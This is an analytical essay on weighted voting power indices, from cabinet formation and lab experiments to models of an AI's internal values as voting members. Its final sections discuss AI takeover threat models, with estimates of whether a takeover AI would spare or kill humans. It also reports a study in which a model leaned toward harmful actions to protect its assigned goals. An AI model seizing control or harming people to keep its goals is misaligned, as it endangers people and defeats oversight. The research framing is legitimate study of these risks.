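Montero then checked 378 governments in 14 countries from 1946 to 2001, the data that Snyder and colleagues had used. The condition held for 262 of them, or 69%, and for about 59% after leaving out trivial cases, such as parliaments where one party had a majority. In Italy it held for only 28%. Where it fails, the smallest parties often do worst. In two of the parliaments that Montero works through, [9; 5, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1] and [17; 9, 8, 5, 4, 4, 1, 1], the smallest parties expect only about 44% of their proportional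 share.

### Who gets the ministries?

Coalition governments offer a test of these predictions because researchers can count each party's cabinet posts. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson argued that coalition partners divide the rewards in proportion to the seats they contribute. Later researchers confirmed this pattern for cabinet posts so often that they call it Gamson's Law. The law conflicts with the bargaining theory wherever the partners' shares of seats differ from their shares of minimum integer weights.

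Cutler, de Marchi and colleagues (2016), in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems*, give the example of a parliament whose parties have 43, 35, 8, 8 and 6 seats. The minimum integer weights are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the party with 35 seats is no stronger than those with 8, and the party with 6 is a dummy. If the two largest parties governed together, they would split the posts 55 to 45 under Gamson's Law, but three to one if posts followed minimum integer weights.

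The bargaining model also implies that the formateur, the party that forms the government, does especially well. In [5; 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], a proposer with 1 vote keeps five ninths of the dollar. Snyder and colleagues reported strong evidence of such an advantage in governments from 1946 to 2001. *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues, 2005) tested bargaining theories over the same period, using minimum integer weights for every parliamentary party.

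Other researchers disputed the result. Paul Warwick and James Druckman found that ministries followed seats very closely and that formateurs gained little. Michael Laver and colleagues found a problem in the data, where the formateur was usually coded as the party of the eventual prime minister. But the first party to try often fails, and after the 1979 election in Belgium it took seven proposals to form a government. The prime minister's post was also used both to identify the formateur and as part of its reward. When Laver and colleagues corrected for this, the advantage disappeared.

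Cutler and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had missed something by looking only at parties already in government. They collected data on 16 parliamentary democracies since 1945, left out parliaments where one party had a majority, and jointly estimated whether a party entered the government and, if it did, what share of the posts it received. They fitted the model to 1,000 random subsamples and tested it on cases they had held back.

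| Average coefficient | Share of minimum integer weight | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|
| On staying out of government | −5.75 | −2.94 |
| On the share of posts, once in | 1.32 | 5.43 |

Pivotal parties were more likely to enter government, even after accounting for how many seats they held. Once in government, they received posts mainly according to their number of seats. In parliaments with more than eight pivotal parties, where the possible coalitions are hard to work out, the number of seats was also the better predictor of which parties entered government.

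Cutler and colleagues suggest that party leaders spend most of their time negotiating a policy programme and divide the ministries afterwards by a familiar rule. If so, the number of ministries is a poor measure of influence, because a party that others need may get policy concessions instead. The evidence on which parties enter government seems more relevant to voting power. It supports the idea that being needed matters more than being large, but it doesn't test the exact values of either index.

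### Weighted votes in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the weights, the quota and the prize, and exclude party loyalty and history. In *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) tested one of the stranger implications of the indices, that an existing member can gain when a new one joins, even if the quota and the old weights stay the same. For example, in [5; 3, 2, 2] the first member has a veto, and each of the others has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/6. If a member with 1 vote joins, giving [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], the two members with 2 votes can win with the newcomer and without the first member, and their indices rise to 1/4.

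Montero and colleagues had subjects propose and vote on divisions of a budget, measured power by average earnings, and found support for the effect. *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) later added a strategic analysis and more experimental evidence. The example above fits a bargaining account as well as the indices. In that account, if members are patient, those with 2 votes expect nothing while the first member has a veto, but they expect 29% each once the newcomer arrives.

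Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy (2009), in *Power and preferences*, confirmed the basic findings with their own data. They also varied how much the players preferred particular partners. Even small changes in these preferences produced statistically significant changes in the players' shares, which makes earnings hard to predict from the voting rule alone.

The experimental procedure also affects the results. In *A methodological note on a weighted voting experiment*, Guerci, Hanaki and colleagues (2014) varied two details of the design by Montero and colleagues: whether subjects kept the same role from round to round, and whether they could approve several proposals at once. Both affected how often subjects formed coalitions with no unnecessary members. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, subjects negotiated in supervised online chat rooms instead. Two standard indices reflected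 their power there, while other indices and simple proportionality did not. That result favours the classical indices over payoffs in proportion to votes, but a measure that fits free discussion need not fit a fixed sequence of proposals.

Other experiments tested whether people notice that votes and power differ. Esposito, Guerci and colleagues (2010), in *An experimental study on learning about voting powers*, put subjects in groups of four to bargain over a fixed amount. Before the bargaining, two of the four chose between options, and their choices together determined how many votes everyone would have. They could see the votes but not the corresponding power. Many learned to choose the option that gave them more power, but they had difficulty anticipating their power under a new distribution of votes.

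Guerci, Hanaki and Watanabe (2015), in *Meaningful learning in weighted voting games*, simplified the task. Subjects chose which of two committees to join, and a theory of voting determined the odds of each payoff. They learned to pick the committee with the higher expected payoff even without feedback on their earnings. Only the subjects without feedback applied what they had learned to a similar problem. Immediate feedback may have encouraged the others to remember which option had paid rather than work out why.

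People can thus learn which position is stronger without understanding the rule behind it. This may be one reason parties' shares of cabinet posts follow their shares of seats, which everyone can see, although party leaders have far more practice at bargaining than experimental subjects.

### Preferences and procedure

Garrett and Tsebelis, the political scientists who had questioned the figures for a Mediterranean bloc, had two broader objections to applying power indices to the European Union. The indices leave out the complicated procedure by which the Commission, the Council and the Parliament make laws together, and they ignore what the members want. Garrett and Tsebelis argued that only governments with neighbouring positions would form a coalition, whereas an index counts an alliance between opposite extremes the same way as any other.

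The objection about preferences applies even to a body of three. Suppose members A, B and C of [51; 49, 49, 2] have positions on a line, with A in the middle and B and C at the ends, and each votes for whichever of the proposal and the status quo is nearer to its position. Whenever they disagree, a member at one end votes against the other two, so A is always on the winning side. The result always matches A's vote, as it would if A were a dictator, although all three members have equal indices. If C is in the middle instead, the result always matches C's vote, although C has only 2 votes.

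Felsenthal and Machover accept that the indices ignore preferences, because *a priori* power describes a rule and does not forecast votes. They still think researchers need to study *a priori* and actual power within one framework. They also object that Garrett and Tsebelis, when restricting coalitions, required only the yes side to consist of neighbours, because the no side should meet the same requirement if members vote on a proposal's merits.

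They reject the objection about procedure more firmly, because the distribution of power within the Council is worth knowing by itself. One can also represent quite intricate procedures by joining several voting bodies into a larger one, with the result of one vote feeding into the next.

This defence works for someone designing a constitution. The designer does not know who will hold the political centre in thirty years, and a rule that suits today's alliances could be unfair once they change. Napel describes comparing roles in this way, without knowing the issues, as a main use of power indices. But the defence gives no reason to expect that a member with an index of 20% will decide a fifth of next year's votes. Even the designer has to choose a probability model, and Gelman and colleagues found that a wrong choice can make the recommended weights unfair.

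### What a zero depends on

This evidence doesn't change which members are dummies, because swings, alliances and preferences affect only how often each combination of votes occurs. Gelman and colleagues include a dummy in one of their examples, a body with 12, 9, 6 and 2 electoral votes under simple majority. The last member would be decisive only if the votes of the others totalled 13 or 14. No combination of 12, 9 and 6 does, so the last member can't be decisive however the votes are correlated. A positive index is a less reliable guide to real influence, because a member's chance of deciding can be almost zero if the combinations that make it decisive hardly ever occur.

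An index value of zero depends on the voting rule being described correctly, including, for example, how it treats abstentions. Felsenthal and Machover explain that in the Council, an abstention counted as a yes under unanimity and as a no under the qualified majority rule, so two options were enough to describe it. In the European Parliament, abstention is a separate third option. Suppose members with 60, 39 and 1 votes decide by a majority of the votes cast. If the largest member abstains, the second decides, and if both abstain, the member with 1 vote decides alone, so neither of the smaller members is a dummy.

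The weights and the quota also have to stay fixed. If the member with 60 votes is a party that splits into two halves of 30, any two of the three largest members can pass a proposal, and the former dummy with 39 votes becomes as powerful as each half. The member with 1 vote remains a dummy.

An index of zero also measures only the influence of a member's vote, so the member may still influence decisions in other ways, such as through a pact or a turn to make proposals.

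## Could an AI's values be said to vote?

A council or a company has a written rule that fixes who votes, how many votes each member casts and how many a proposal needs, but nobody has written such a rule for the values of an AI system. Anyone who describes the system's decisions as a vote is therefore proposing an internal voting model, which has to specify what the members are, how much weight each has, and what quota or other rule turns their votes into a decision. The best-known models draw on ideas about how people and markets make decisions, and they differ on all three points.

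### A parliament of moral theories

Someone who does not know which moral theory is right faces moral uncertainty. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed that such a person imagine a parliament, an idea developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each theory is a member whose weight, its share of the delegates, is the probability that the person gives it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

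The obvious quota, a simple majority, allows dictators. In Bostrom's example, a person gives 90% probability to moral egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests, and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that they should maximise everyone's total happiness. With a 50% threshold, the egoist delegates have absolute power and no reason to bargain. Bostrom considers this threshold artificial and removes it by having the delegates act as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

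Newberry and Ord (2021) call this rule proportional chances voting in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. If the lottery really took place, no member with any weight would be a dummy. A member with 10% of the votes could move ten percentage points of probability from one option to another, however the others voted. Influence would be proportional to weight, even in a body of two or three members.

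But in both proposals the delegates only believe that there will be a lottery. The option with the most votes wins, because a lottery would sometimes select an option that almost everyone rejects. A small delegation's protection therefore comes from the bargaining before the vote. Suppose the parliament has to decide on a career and a donation. For the egoists, getting their way is worth 100 on the career and 1 on the donation. For the utilitarians, it is worth 1 on the career and 100 on the donation, measured on their own scale. If a lottery settled both decisions, the egoists would expect 90.9 and the utilitarians 10.1. If the egoists give way on the donation in return for the career, each side gets 100, so both prefer the deal. If the egoists knew that the majority would decide, they could win both votes without a deal and get 101.

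If the delegates face a single yes-or-no question with no room for compromise, their belief in a lottery doesn't change the result. The egoists outvote the utilitarians, who are still dummies.

The decision rule can matter as much as the weights. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira ordering dinner. She gives 40% probability to a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts vertebrates, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to an absolute ban on eating pork. If her most probable theory decides alone, she orders pork pie. If each theory approves every option it permits, linguine with clams wins with 50%. If delegates representing the theories bargain under the threat of a lottery, Newberry and Ord expect them to settle on lentil curry, which none of them strongly opposes. Someone who knew the exact weights of an AI's values would still need to know the rule to predict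 its choices.

It may also be unclear what counts as one member. Newberry and Ord describe a person who assigns 10% probability to egoism and 90% to utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it. If the most probable theory decides, egoism wins with 10% against 9% for each version. In their parliament the delegates vote individually, so it does not matter whether the utilitarians form one party or ten. The grouping can matter a lot in a body whose members vote as blocks, and there is no agreed way to divide an AI's values into separate members.

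### A committee in which everyone has a veto

The AI researcher John Wentworth proposed a model without weights. Its members are "subagents", each with its own utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The system changes state only if no subagent objects, so every member has a veto. Wentworth had been thinking about financial markets, where a trade goes ahead only if everyone involved agrees.

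*Why Not Subagents?*, in which Wentworth later revised the argument, explains the model with two people sharing a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Occasionally they can swap their pizza for a random other one, and they do so only if both prefer the new one. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

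No single utility function describes this pair. If each veto meant indifference, mushroom would be as good as anchovy and anchovy as good as pepperoni, so mushroom would be as good as pepperoni. But both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Wentworth had thought that a system could go on behaving like this without wasting anything. According to *Why Not Subagents?*, the members can do better by giving up some of their vetoes. John promises to accept changes from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises to accept changes from anchovy to pepperoni. A mushroom pizza can then become a pepperoni pizza in two steps. One kind of offer may be more common than the other, which would make the deal unfair, so a random draw determines whether each promise takes effect. With the right probabilities, the pair get anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which benefits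 them both. Once the members have made every deal of this kind, the committee behaves like an agent with a single utility function.

The members keep their influence in this process, because each gives up a veto only in return for something it values more. The argument assumes that they can make binding commitments and that they agree about which offers are likely. *Why Not Subagents?* presents the argument as an intuitive sketch and acknowledges that bargaining could break down.

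A veto also works only if the system can stay as it is. If it must choose between two new options, a unanimity rule produces no decision when its members disagree.

### Drives that bid for plans

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, makes the members less like people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, that form through reward. For example, a person finds a friend's smile rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke, and over time a friendship shard forms. Supporters expect values to form in a similar way in AI systems that learn from rewards.

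In shard theory, the voting members are shards, which influence decisions by bidding for plans. A shard bids most strongly in situations like those in which it formed, so the members' weights change with the context. The theory does not specify how the bids combine into a decision, so it has no quota.

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* tries to quantify the idea. Its example is a hypothetical agent with one shard for eating doughnuts and another for staying thin, each with a bidding power for several contexts.

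| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |

If the shard with more bids decides, the thinness shard is a dummy when there is a doughnut in the room, but a dictator when there is a mirror instead. The framework doesn't specify whether to add or multiply the bids when several contexts apply at once. With a doughnut and a mirror in the room and another doughnut next door, the bids are 16 to 12 if added and 50 to 10 if multiplied. It is also unclear whether a second doughnut in the same room should count as much as the first.

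A model whose weights can change with every situation could fit almost any behaviour. Under the framework, two results would therefore count against a particular set of shards. Either no consistent assignment of bids to contexts predicts what the agent does, or the assignment is no simpler than a list of every situation and the agent's move in it. The framework includes a proposal to test this on a small simulated agent that moves between rooms with doughnuts and mirrors, but no report of such a test.

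### Adding up instead of voting

An agent can have several values without holding any kind of vote among them. In the usual picture from decision theory, it scores each option x by adding up how good x is according to each value, multiplied by that value's weight, and picks the option with the highest score:

score(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + ... + wₙuₙ(x)

The main objection to internal voting models is that a fixed vote depends only on which option each value favours, whereas a weighted sum also depends on how much difference the options make to each value. Suppose values A, B and C have weights of 60%, 39% and 1%, as in the earlier voting body where A is a dictator. On a scale from 0 to 1, A prefers option X to option Y by 0.01, B is indifferent, and C prefers Y by 1. X wins the vote. In the sum, X gains 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 from A and Y gains 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 from C, so Y wins.

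The table shows how often reversing one value's preference would reverse the choice under each of the two rules, for this body and for one with weights of 49%, 49% and 2%. The calculations assume that each value's preference between two options is independent of the others' and equally likely to lie anywhere between the strongest preference for one option and the strongest preference for the other. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a published study.

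| Weights | Value | Fixed vote | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | Either value with 49% | 50% | 50% |
| 49, 49, 2 | Value with 2% | 50% | 2% |
| 60, 39, 1 | Value with 60% | 100% | 67% |
| 60, 39, 1 | Value with 39% | 0 | 33% |
| 60, 39, 1 | Value with 1% | 0 | 0.8% |

When preferences are added up, neither of these two bodies has a dummy, but the member with 2% loses its surprising power. It now decides the outcome only when the two large members' preferences almost cancel out or are both very weak.

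A simple-majority vote is a special case of the weighted sum in which every value always prefers one option to the other at full strength, so every decision matters equally to every value. How well voting describes an AI depends partly on how close its decisions are to that case.

Newberry and Ord compare the weighted sum to range voting, in which each voter gives every option a score and the highest total wins. They also describe its main danger, which philosophers call fanaticism. If the scores have no upper limit, a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate someone's decisions even if they thought the theory very improbable. Fixed votes prevent this, because a member cannot gain votes by treating more decisions as vital. The scale in the table also prevents it, because a value with 1% of the weight can contribute at most 0.01 to the comparison.

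An AI could also mix the two approaches, adding up most considerations but treating a few as prohibitions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) contrasts "compensatory" weighing, where enough of one good can make up for the loss of another, with theories in which some moral constraints act as vetoes or take absolute priority.

### Do language models choose by a consistent ranking?

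Voting and weighted sums can produce different patterns of behaviour. Suppose three equally weighted theories rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so the choices form a cycle. A weighted sum with fixed scores cannot produce this cycle, because each option has a single score.

Many of a language model's choices fit a single ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as two policies or saving people in different countries. They fitted a utility ranking for each model and type of outcome, and the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

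*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found much less order in moral judgements. Five models judged which of two acts was worse when the acts violated different principles, such as care, loyalty and sanctity. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer for every pair. The model favoured that answer with a probability of at least 90% for every pair in only 8 sets.

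Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model was sampling from several consistent rankings. A lottery among values would produce this pattern if each value had a fixed ranking and always voted for its top-ranked option. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted such a mixture. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, but for three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

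The irregular choices are not good evidence of a majority vote either. In 26 of 30 comparisons, showing the same pairs in the opposite order changed the ranking or whether there was one. The moral principles had not changed, so wording and position must have affected the answers. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which could matter because other studies have found that models reach different conclusions when they can elaborate.

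*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mix for choices between investment portfolios. The models largely satisfied the axioms of utility theory but violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not change the preference between the other two. This violation does not show that a vote took place. Many voting rules violate the principle, but Newberry and Ord note that some methods of putting different theories' scores on a common scale also conflict with it.

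### Do the stakes matter?

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) is the most direct test of a weighted sum. Jaipersaud and Creager gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model, a series of goals that it could preserve only by doing something harmful.

They had already asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and used the answers to place the goals on one scale and the harms on another. They then tested whether the goal's importance and the harm's severity had separate effects that added up. In cases left out of the fitting, the two scales explained more than half of the variation in how strongly the model leaned towards harm. The model leaned more towards the harmful act when the goal was more important, and more towards refusal when the harm was more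 severe.

This counts against a fixed vote between "achieve the goal" and "avoid harm". With two members and a simple majority, the heavier one would win every time, however trivial the goal or terrible the harm. Giving each goal and each harm its own weight could solve this problem, but the larger weight would then decide the outcome, just as it would in a sum. To distinguish voting from summing, researchers would need conflicts among three or more values, where two weak preferences might outvote a strong one.

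Models are also sensitive to degree when they choose between ordinary products. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of products. On average, models chose the premium version 15 percentage points less often when its relative price doubled and 44 points more often when its relative quality doubled.

Context also had a large effect. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade rather than as routine. Sun and colleagues were testing a theory of human choice in which such hints make buyers care more about quality and less about price, but only 26% of the combinations of model and hint showed both changes. The results support shard theory's general claim that context matters, but they do not show a simple transfer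 of weight from price to quality.

A ranking that describes a model's choices may also have little effect on the rest of its behaviour. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models directly to try hard improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task.

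When Jaipersaud and Creager moved their conflicts into simulated workplaces, the model seldom took the harmful action, mainly because most runs ended before the model either acted or refused. A low rate of harm in such a test therefore does not show that the value of avoiding harm outweighed the goal.

### Values inside the network

Other researchers have looked for values in the internal activity of language models. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracts a direction in this activity for each of ten basic human values, including benevolence and power. These directions are candidates for voting members. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) represents a conflict between two values as the difference between two internal quantities. In five models, this difference predicted the outcome for pairs of values not used in the fitting, although it failed for some pairs. *Beyond Behavioural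 Trade-Offs* (2026) finds that one can read from a model's activity whether pain or pleasure is promised and how intense it is.

These findings fit a weighted sum better than a vote, because they involve amounts. But a signal that researchers can read may have little effect on the outcome. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines conflicts between the user's request and the system prompt, which normally carries the developer's instructions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts, yet researchers could read a signal in its activity about how to resolve them. Strengthening that signal in one layer raised genuine compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. Directions in the model's activity that better distinguished the cases were often poor at changing the result.

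No study has measured how often a particular value is pivotal in an AI system's decisions. To measure this, researchers would have to reverse which option the value favors, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and count how many choices changed across a representative range of decisions. Steering experiments like the one on Llama use a similar technique, but they measure how far a strong intervention can push a model in selected conflicts, not how often the value decides the outcome without intervention.

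### AI systems that do hold votes

Several models working together can vote. Zhou and Ackerman had a panel of three language models judge the quality of the work by majority vote, so each judge had the same formal power. One can also ask a single model to consider several moral views separately. A prompt in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) has the model rate an act in percentages under justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense, then give an overall rating. This is closer to range voting, except that no fixed formula turns the five ratings into the overall one.

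Power indices apply directly to ensembles, in which several trained models classify the same item and the most common answer wins. Earlier researchers treated some ensembles as weighted voting bodies. In *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026) give every model one vote and break ties at random. They found fast ways to calculate exact Banzhaf and Shapley values in this case, and used them to decide which models to keep and to combine prompts for image-classification models.

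Here, a model's Banzhaf value measures how much it contributes to correct answers, so it can be negative. Suppose two of three models classify an item correctly and the third doesn't. Each correct model has a value of 1/2 for that item. The third has a value of −1/4, because adding its vote to that of one correct model creates a tie, which lowers the chance of a right answer from 1 to 1/2.

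## When would a weak pro-human value decide what an AI does

If an AI took control of the world, it could probably keep humanity alive with a tiny fraction of its resources. In 2023 Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, who both work on AI safety, argued online about whether an AI would care enough to do so. They were discussing very weak kindness, enough for a trivial effort to help a weaker species but not for a large sacrifice.

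Christiano thought Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were about 90% confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to weaker beings. That seemed hard to reconcile with the only available example, humans, who by his estimate would together spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures existed. He argued that an AI with messy and varied motivations would have many chances to acquire a kind one, and that training would hardly select against a motivation that uses so few resources. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

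Soares agreed that a trillionth of an AI's resources, spent in exactly the right way, would give current humans a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but doubted whether an AI's concern would take that form. Soares guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than grant its wishes. Christiano replied that people normally try something else when they learn their help is unwelcome, and that leaving a species alone requires no deep theory of what it wants. By the end, Soares thought it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep humans around and warp them in some direction it preferred.

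In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping them only as digital copies might use more like a trillionth. Greenblatt guessed that there was an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either its own or because someone else would compensate it, and about a 70% chance that this motivation would both exist and be sufficient. It might be insufficient if the AI was impatient, if several AIs were racing each other, or if the AI never acted on such a minor aim. In the comments, Greenblatt later put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on this at about 35%.

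These guesses are about deaths from industrial expansion. Greenblatt thought a very weak motivation would do little to stop an AI from killing people to gain or keep power, and put the overall chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25%. In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin expected either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back and were unlikely to die merely as a side effect of construction.

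### A share of resources is not a share of votes

Christiano described the strength of an AI's kindness both as the share of resources it would spend on weak agents and as the weight of that preference relative to its others. He also described it as the fraction of subagents that were kind, if the AI worked like an economy of subagents.

These descriptions agree if each value has its own budget. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a similar rule in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, where donors who are unsure which moral theory is right split their money among charities in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend each one. Under this rule, a pro-human value with a weight of 0.001 would control a thousandth of an AI's resources, at least a million times what Greenblatt thinks sparing humanity would require. But if the AI decides how to use all its resources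 by a weighted vote among its values, a value with a thousandth of the votes may have no influence on the decision.

A comment on Greenblatt's essay makes a related objection that doesn't involve voting. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, even if saving the Earth required only one galaxy in a billion, an AI might prefer to use that galaxy for something else. Greenblatt answered that "slight caring" meant being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources even after learning how much could be done with a billionth. The reply was that this is a sensible description of some human behaviour and of "parliaments of subagents", but a poor fit for AI systems that learn from rewards.

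A small party in a parliament gets a fixed share of what the parliament controls only under particular rules, which don't include simple majority voting.

### How often would a value with a thousandth of the weight decide?

Suppose a pro-human value has a weight of 0.001, and a plan goes ahead if the values that support it together have more than half of the total weight. The figures for this and the later cases are calculated from the definitions, not taken from a published study.

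If another value has more than half the weight, it is a dictator and the pro-human value is a dummy. The pro-human value can also be a dummy without a dictator. Suppose it has a weight of 0.001 and the other three values have 0.40, 0.35 and 0.249. Any two of those three have at least 0.599 together, which is enough to pass a plan. Any one of them has at most 0.401 with the pro-human value's support, which is not enough. The pro-human value therefore never changes the outcome, and the value with 0.249 has as much power as the one with 0.40.

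If there are only two other values, with 0.4995 each, the pro-human value decides whenever they disagree and is as powerful as either. But if 0.0005 of the weight moves from one large value to the other, the larger has exactly half and gains a veto, and the pro-human value is pivotal only a quarter of the time. If 0.001 moves, the larger value has 0.5005 and the pro-human value is a dummy. If every division of the remaining weight between two values is equally likely, there is about a 0.1% chance that the pro-human value has any influence. With three other values, the chance is about 0.3%.

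The pro-human value would have some influence among forty other values whose weights are similar to one another but unequal. If all the values vote independently, as if by coin toss, the pro-human value is pivotal in about 0.5% of decisions. A typical one of the forty has 25 times its weight and is pivotal about 25 times as often, so influence is close to proportional to weight. As before, this depends on the weights being unequal. If the forty others had exactly equal weights, the pro-human value would be pivotal in 12.5% of decisions, and with forty-one equal others it would be a dummy.

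A weight of one trillionth changes some of these results much more than others.

| Rule and other values | Pivotal with a weight of 0.001 | Pivotal with a weight of one trillionth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, one value above half | never | never |
| Simple majority, three values in the ratio 40 : 35 : 25 | never | never |
| Simple majority, two equal values | 50% | 50% |
| Simple majority, forty similar but unequal values | about 0.5% | about 5 × 10⁻¹² |
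| Unanimity, forty other values | about 9 × 10⁻¹³ | about 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| A real lottery, any other values | 0.1% | 10⁻¹² |

The weights of two equal values would now have to match to within a trillionth of the total, which is extremely unlikely. With forty unequal values, the earlier estimate for a tiny member implies that the pro-human value would be decisive in about one vote in 200 billion. An AI that made a million decisions a second would reach such a vote about every two days, and that vote could be about anything.

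### Vetoes and lotteries

Under a unanimity rule, a pro-human value with a weight of even a trillionth could block any plan that would harm people, but it would have almost no power to initiate action in Coleman's sense.

Whether this veto protects anyone therefore depends on what happens when no plan passes. If the AI leaves the Earth alone until all its values support a plan for it, one objection is enough to protect the Earth. But if factories are already spreading and stopping them requires a new decision, any other value can veto that decision.

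A capable agent is also unlikely to require unanimity among its values. If 41 values each voted by coin toss, only one plan in 2.2 trillion would pass. More plans would pass if the values mostly agreed, but training that rewards an AI for getting things done would presumably still favour a less restrictive rule.

If a real lottery settled a single irreversible choice about humanity, a pro-human value with a weight of 0.001 would have a 0.1% chance of saving us. If the choice is repeated, the odds get worse, because humanity survives only if the pro-human value wins every time. The chance of surviving two independent lotteries is one in a million. The writer who made the peach comparison makes much the same point about an AI that chooses at random but favours what it cares about more. If converting the Earth to another use takes many steps, the AI has many chances to go back to the option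 it prefers.

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, the lottery is only a threat to make the delegates bargain. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* analyses a similar rule for an AI that acts on behalf of billions of people. Under that rule, even a large majority would have to negotiate with a small minority, because it could lose everything to them.

How much a pro-human value would gain from such bargaining depends on its weight. Suppose humans would get all the AI's resources if that value won the draw, and the worth of resources to the other values is proportional to their amount. If the pro-human value has a weight of 0.001, the draw gives the other values an expected loss of a thousandth of the resources, so they should be willing to give up a billionth to avoid it. If its weight is one trillionth, they should give up no more than a trillionth. That might be enough for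 digital copies of people but not for preserving the Earth, if preserving the Earth takes anything close to a billionth.

The threshold is similar if the AI adds up its values. Suppose that sparing humanity completely satisfies the pro-human value and reduces the satisfaction of the other values by a billionth. The AI then spares humanity if the pro-human weight is more than about a billionth.

This bargaining power comes from what the value would do if it won. If the only question is the fate of the Earth and the pro-human value concerns nothing else, the other values lose very little by leaving the outcome to chance, so they have no reason to compromise. The pro-human value would need to trade its chances of winning other decisions, which it may not care about. A worse consequence, described in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, is that someone who wants to harm everyone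 else gains more from this kind of negotiation the more harm they want to do, because the others will concede more to avoid it. The essay considers this a serious danger when the members are people, and less of one when they are moral theories, since few theories favor hurting other theories. Nobody knows whether an AI's values would be more like people or moral theories in this respect.

### Will the other values split?

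Under simple majority, a weak value can decide an issue only if the others are almost evenly divided. The figure of 0.5% for forty other values is an average over issues on which each of them is equally likely to vote either way, and the fate of the Earth may not be such an issue.

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) defines a member's actual power in a way that depends on the other members' preferences, though it still treats *a priori* power as worth studying. The two could differ greatly for a pro-human value, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more energy and matter. If all forty other values gain from using the Earth's energy and matter, they all vote to do so, and the pro-human value has no influence on this issue even if it often decides others.

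If the other votes lean strongly one way, the pro-human value has almost as little influence as if they all agreed. If each of the forty votes independently has an 80% chance of favouring the use of the Earth's resources, the pro-human value's chance of being pivotal falls from 0.5% to about one in a million. At 90%, it is less than one in a billion.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formally examines how far agents with different goals agree about power. It counts an agent as more powerful when the agent can bring about a larger set of possible results, and it compares four definitions of "larger". Under all four, agents with different final goals tend to seek power in at least a weak sense. But the definitions leave many pairs of situations unranked, so they cannot always predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose. The argument that an AI's values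 would all vote the same way on resources is therefore plausible but unproven.

Some of an AI's values may also require few resources. The AI might care about keeping promises or following certain rules, and Greenblatt mentions that it might dislike change. If values like these held nearly half the weight, a weak concern for people could decide the outcome, but only if those values also weighed against the plan, for different reasons.

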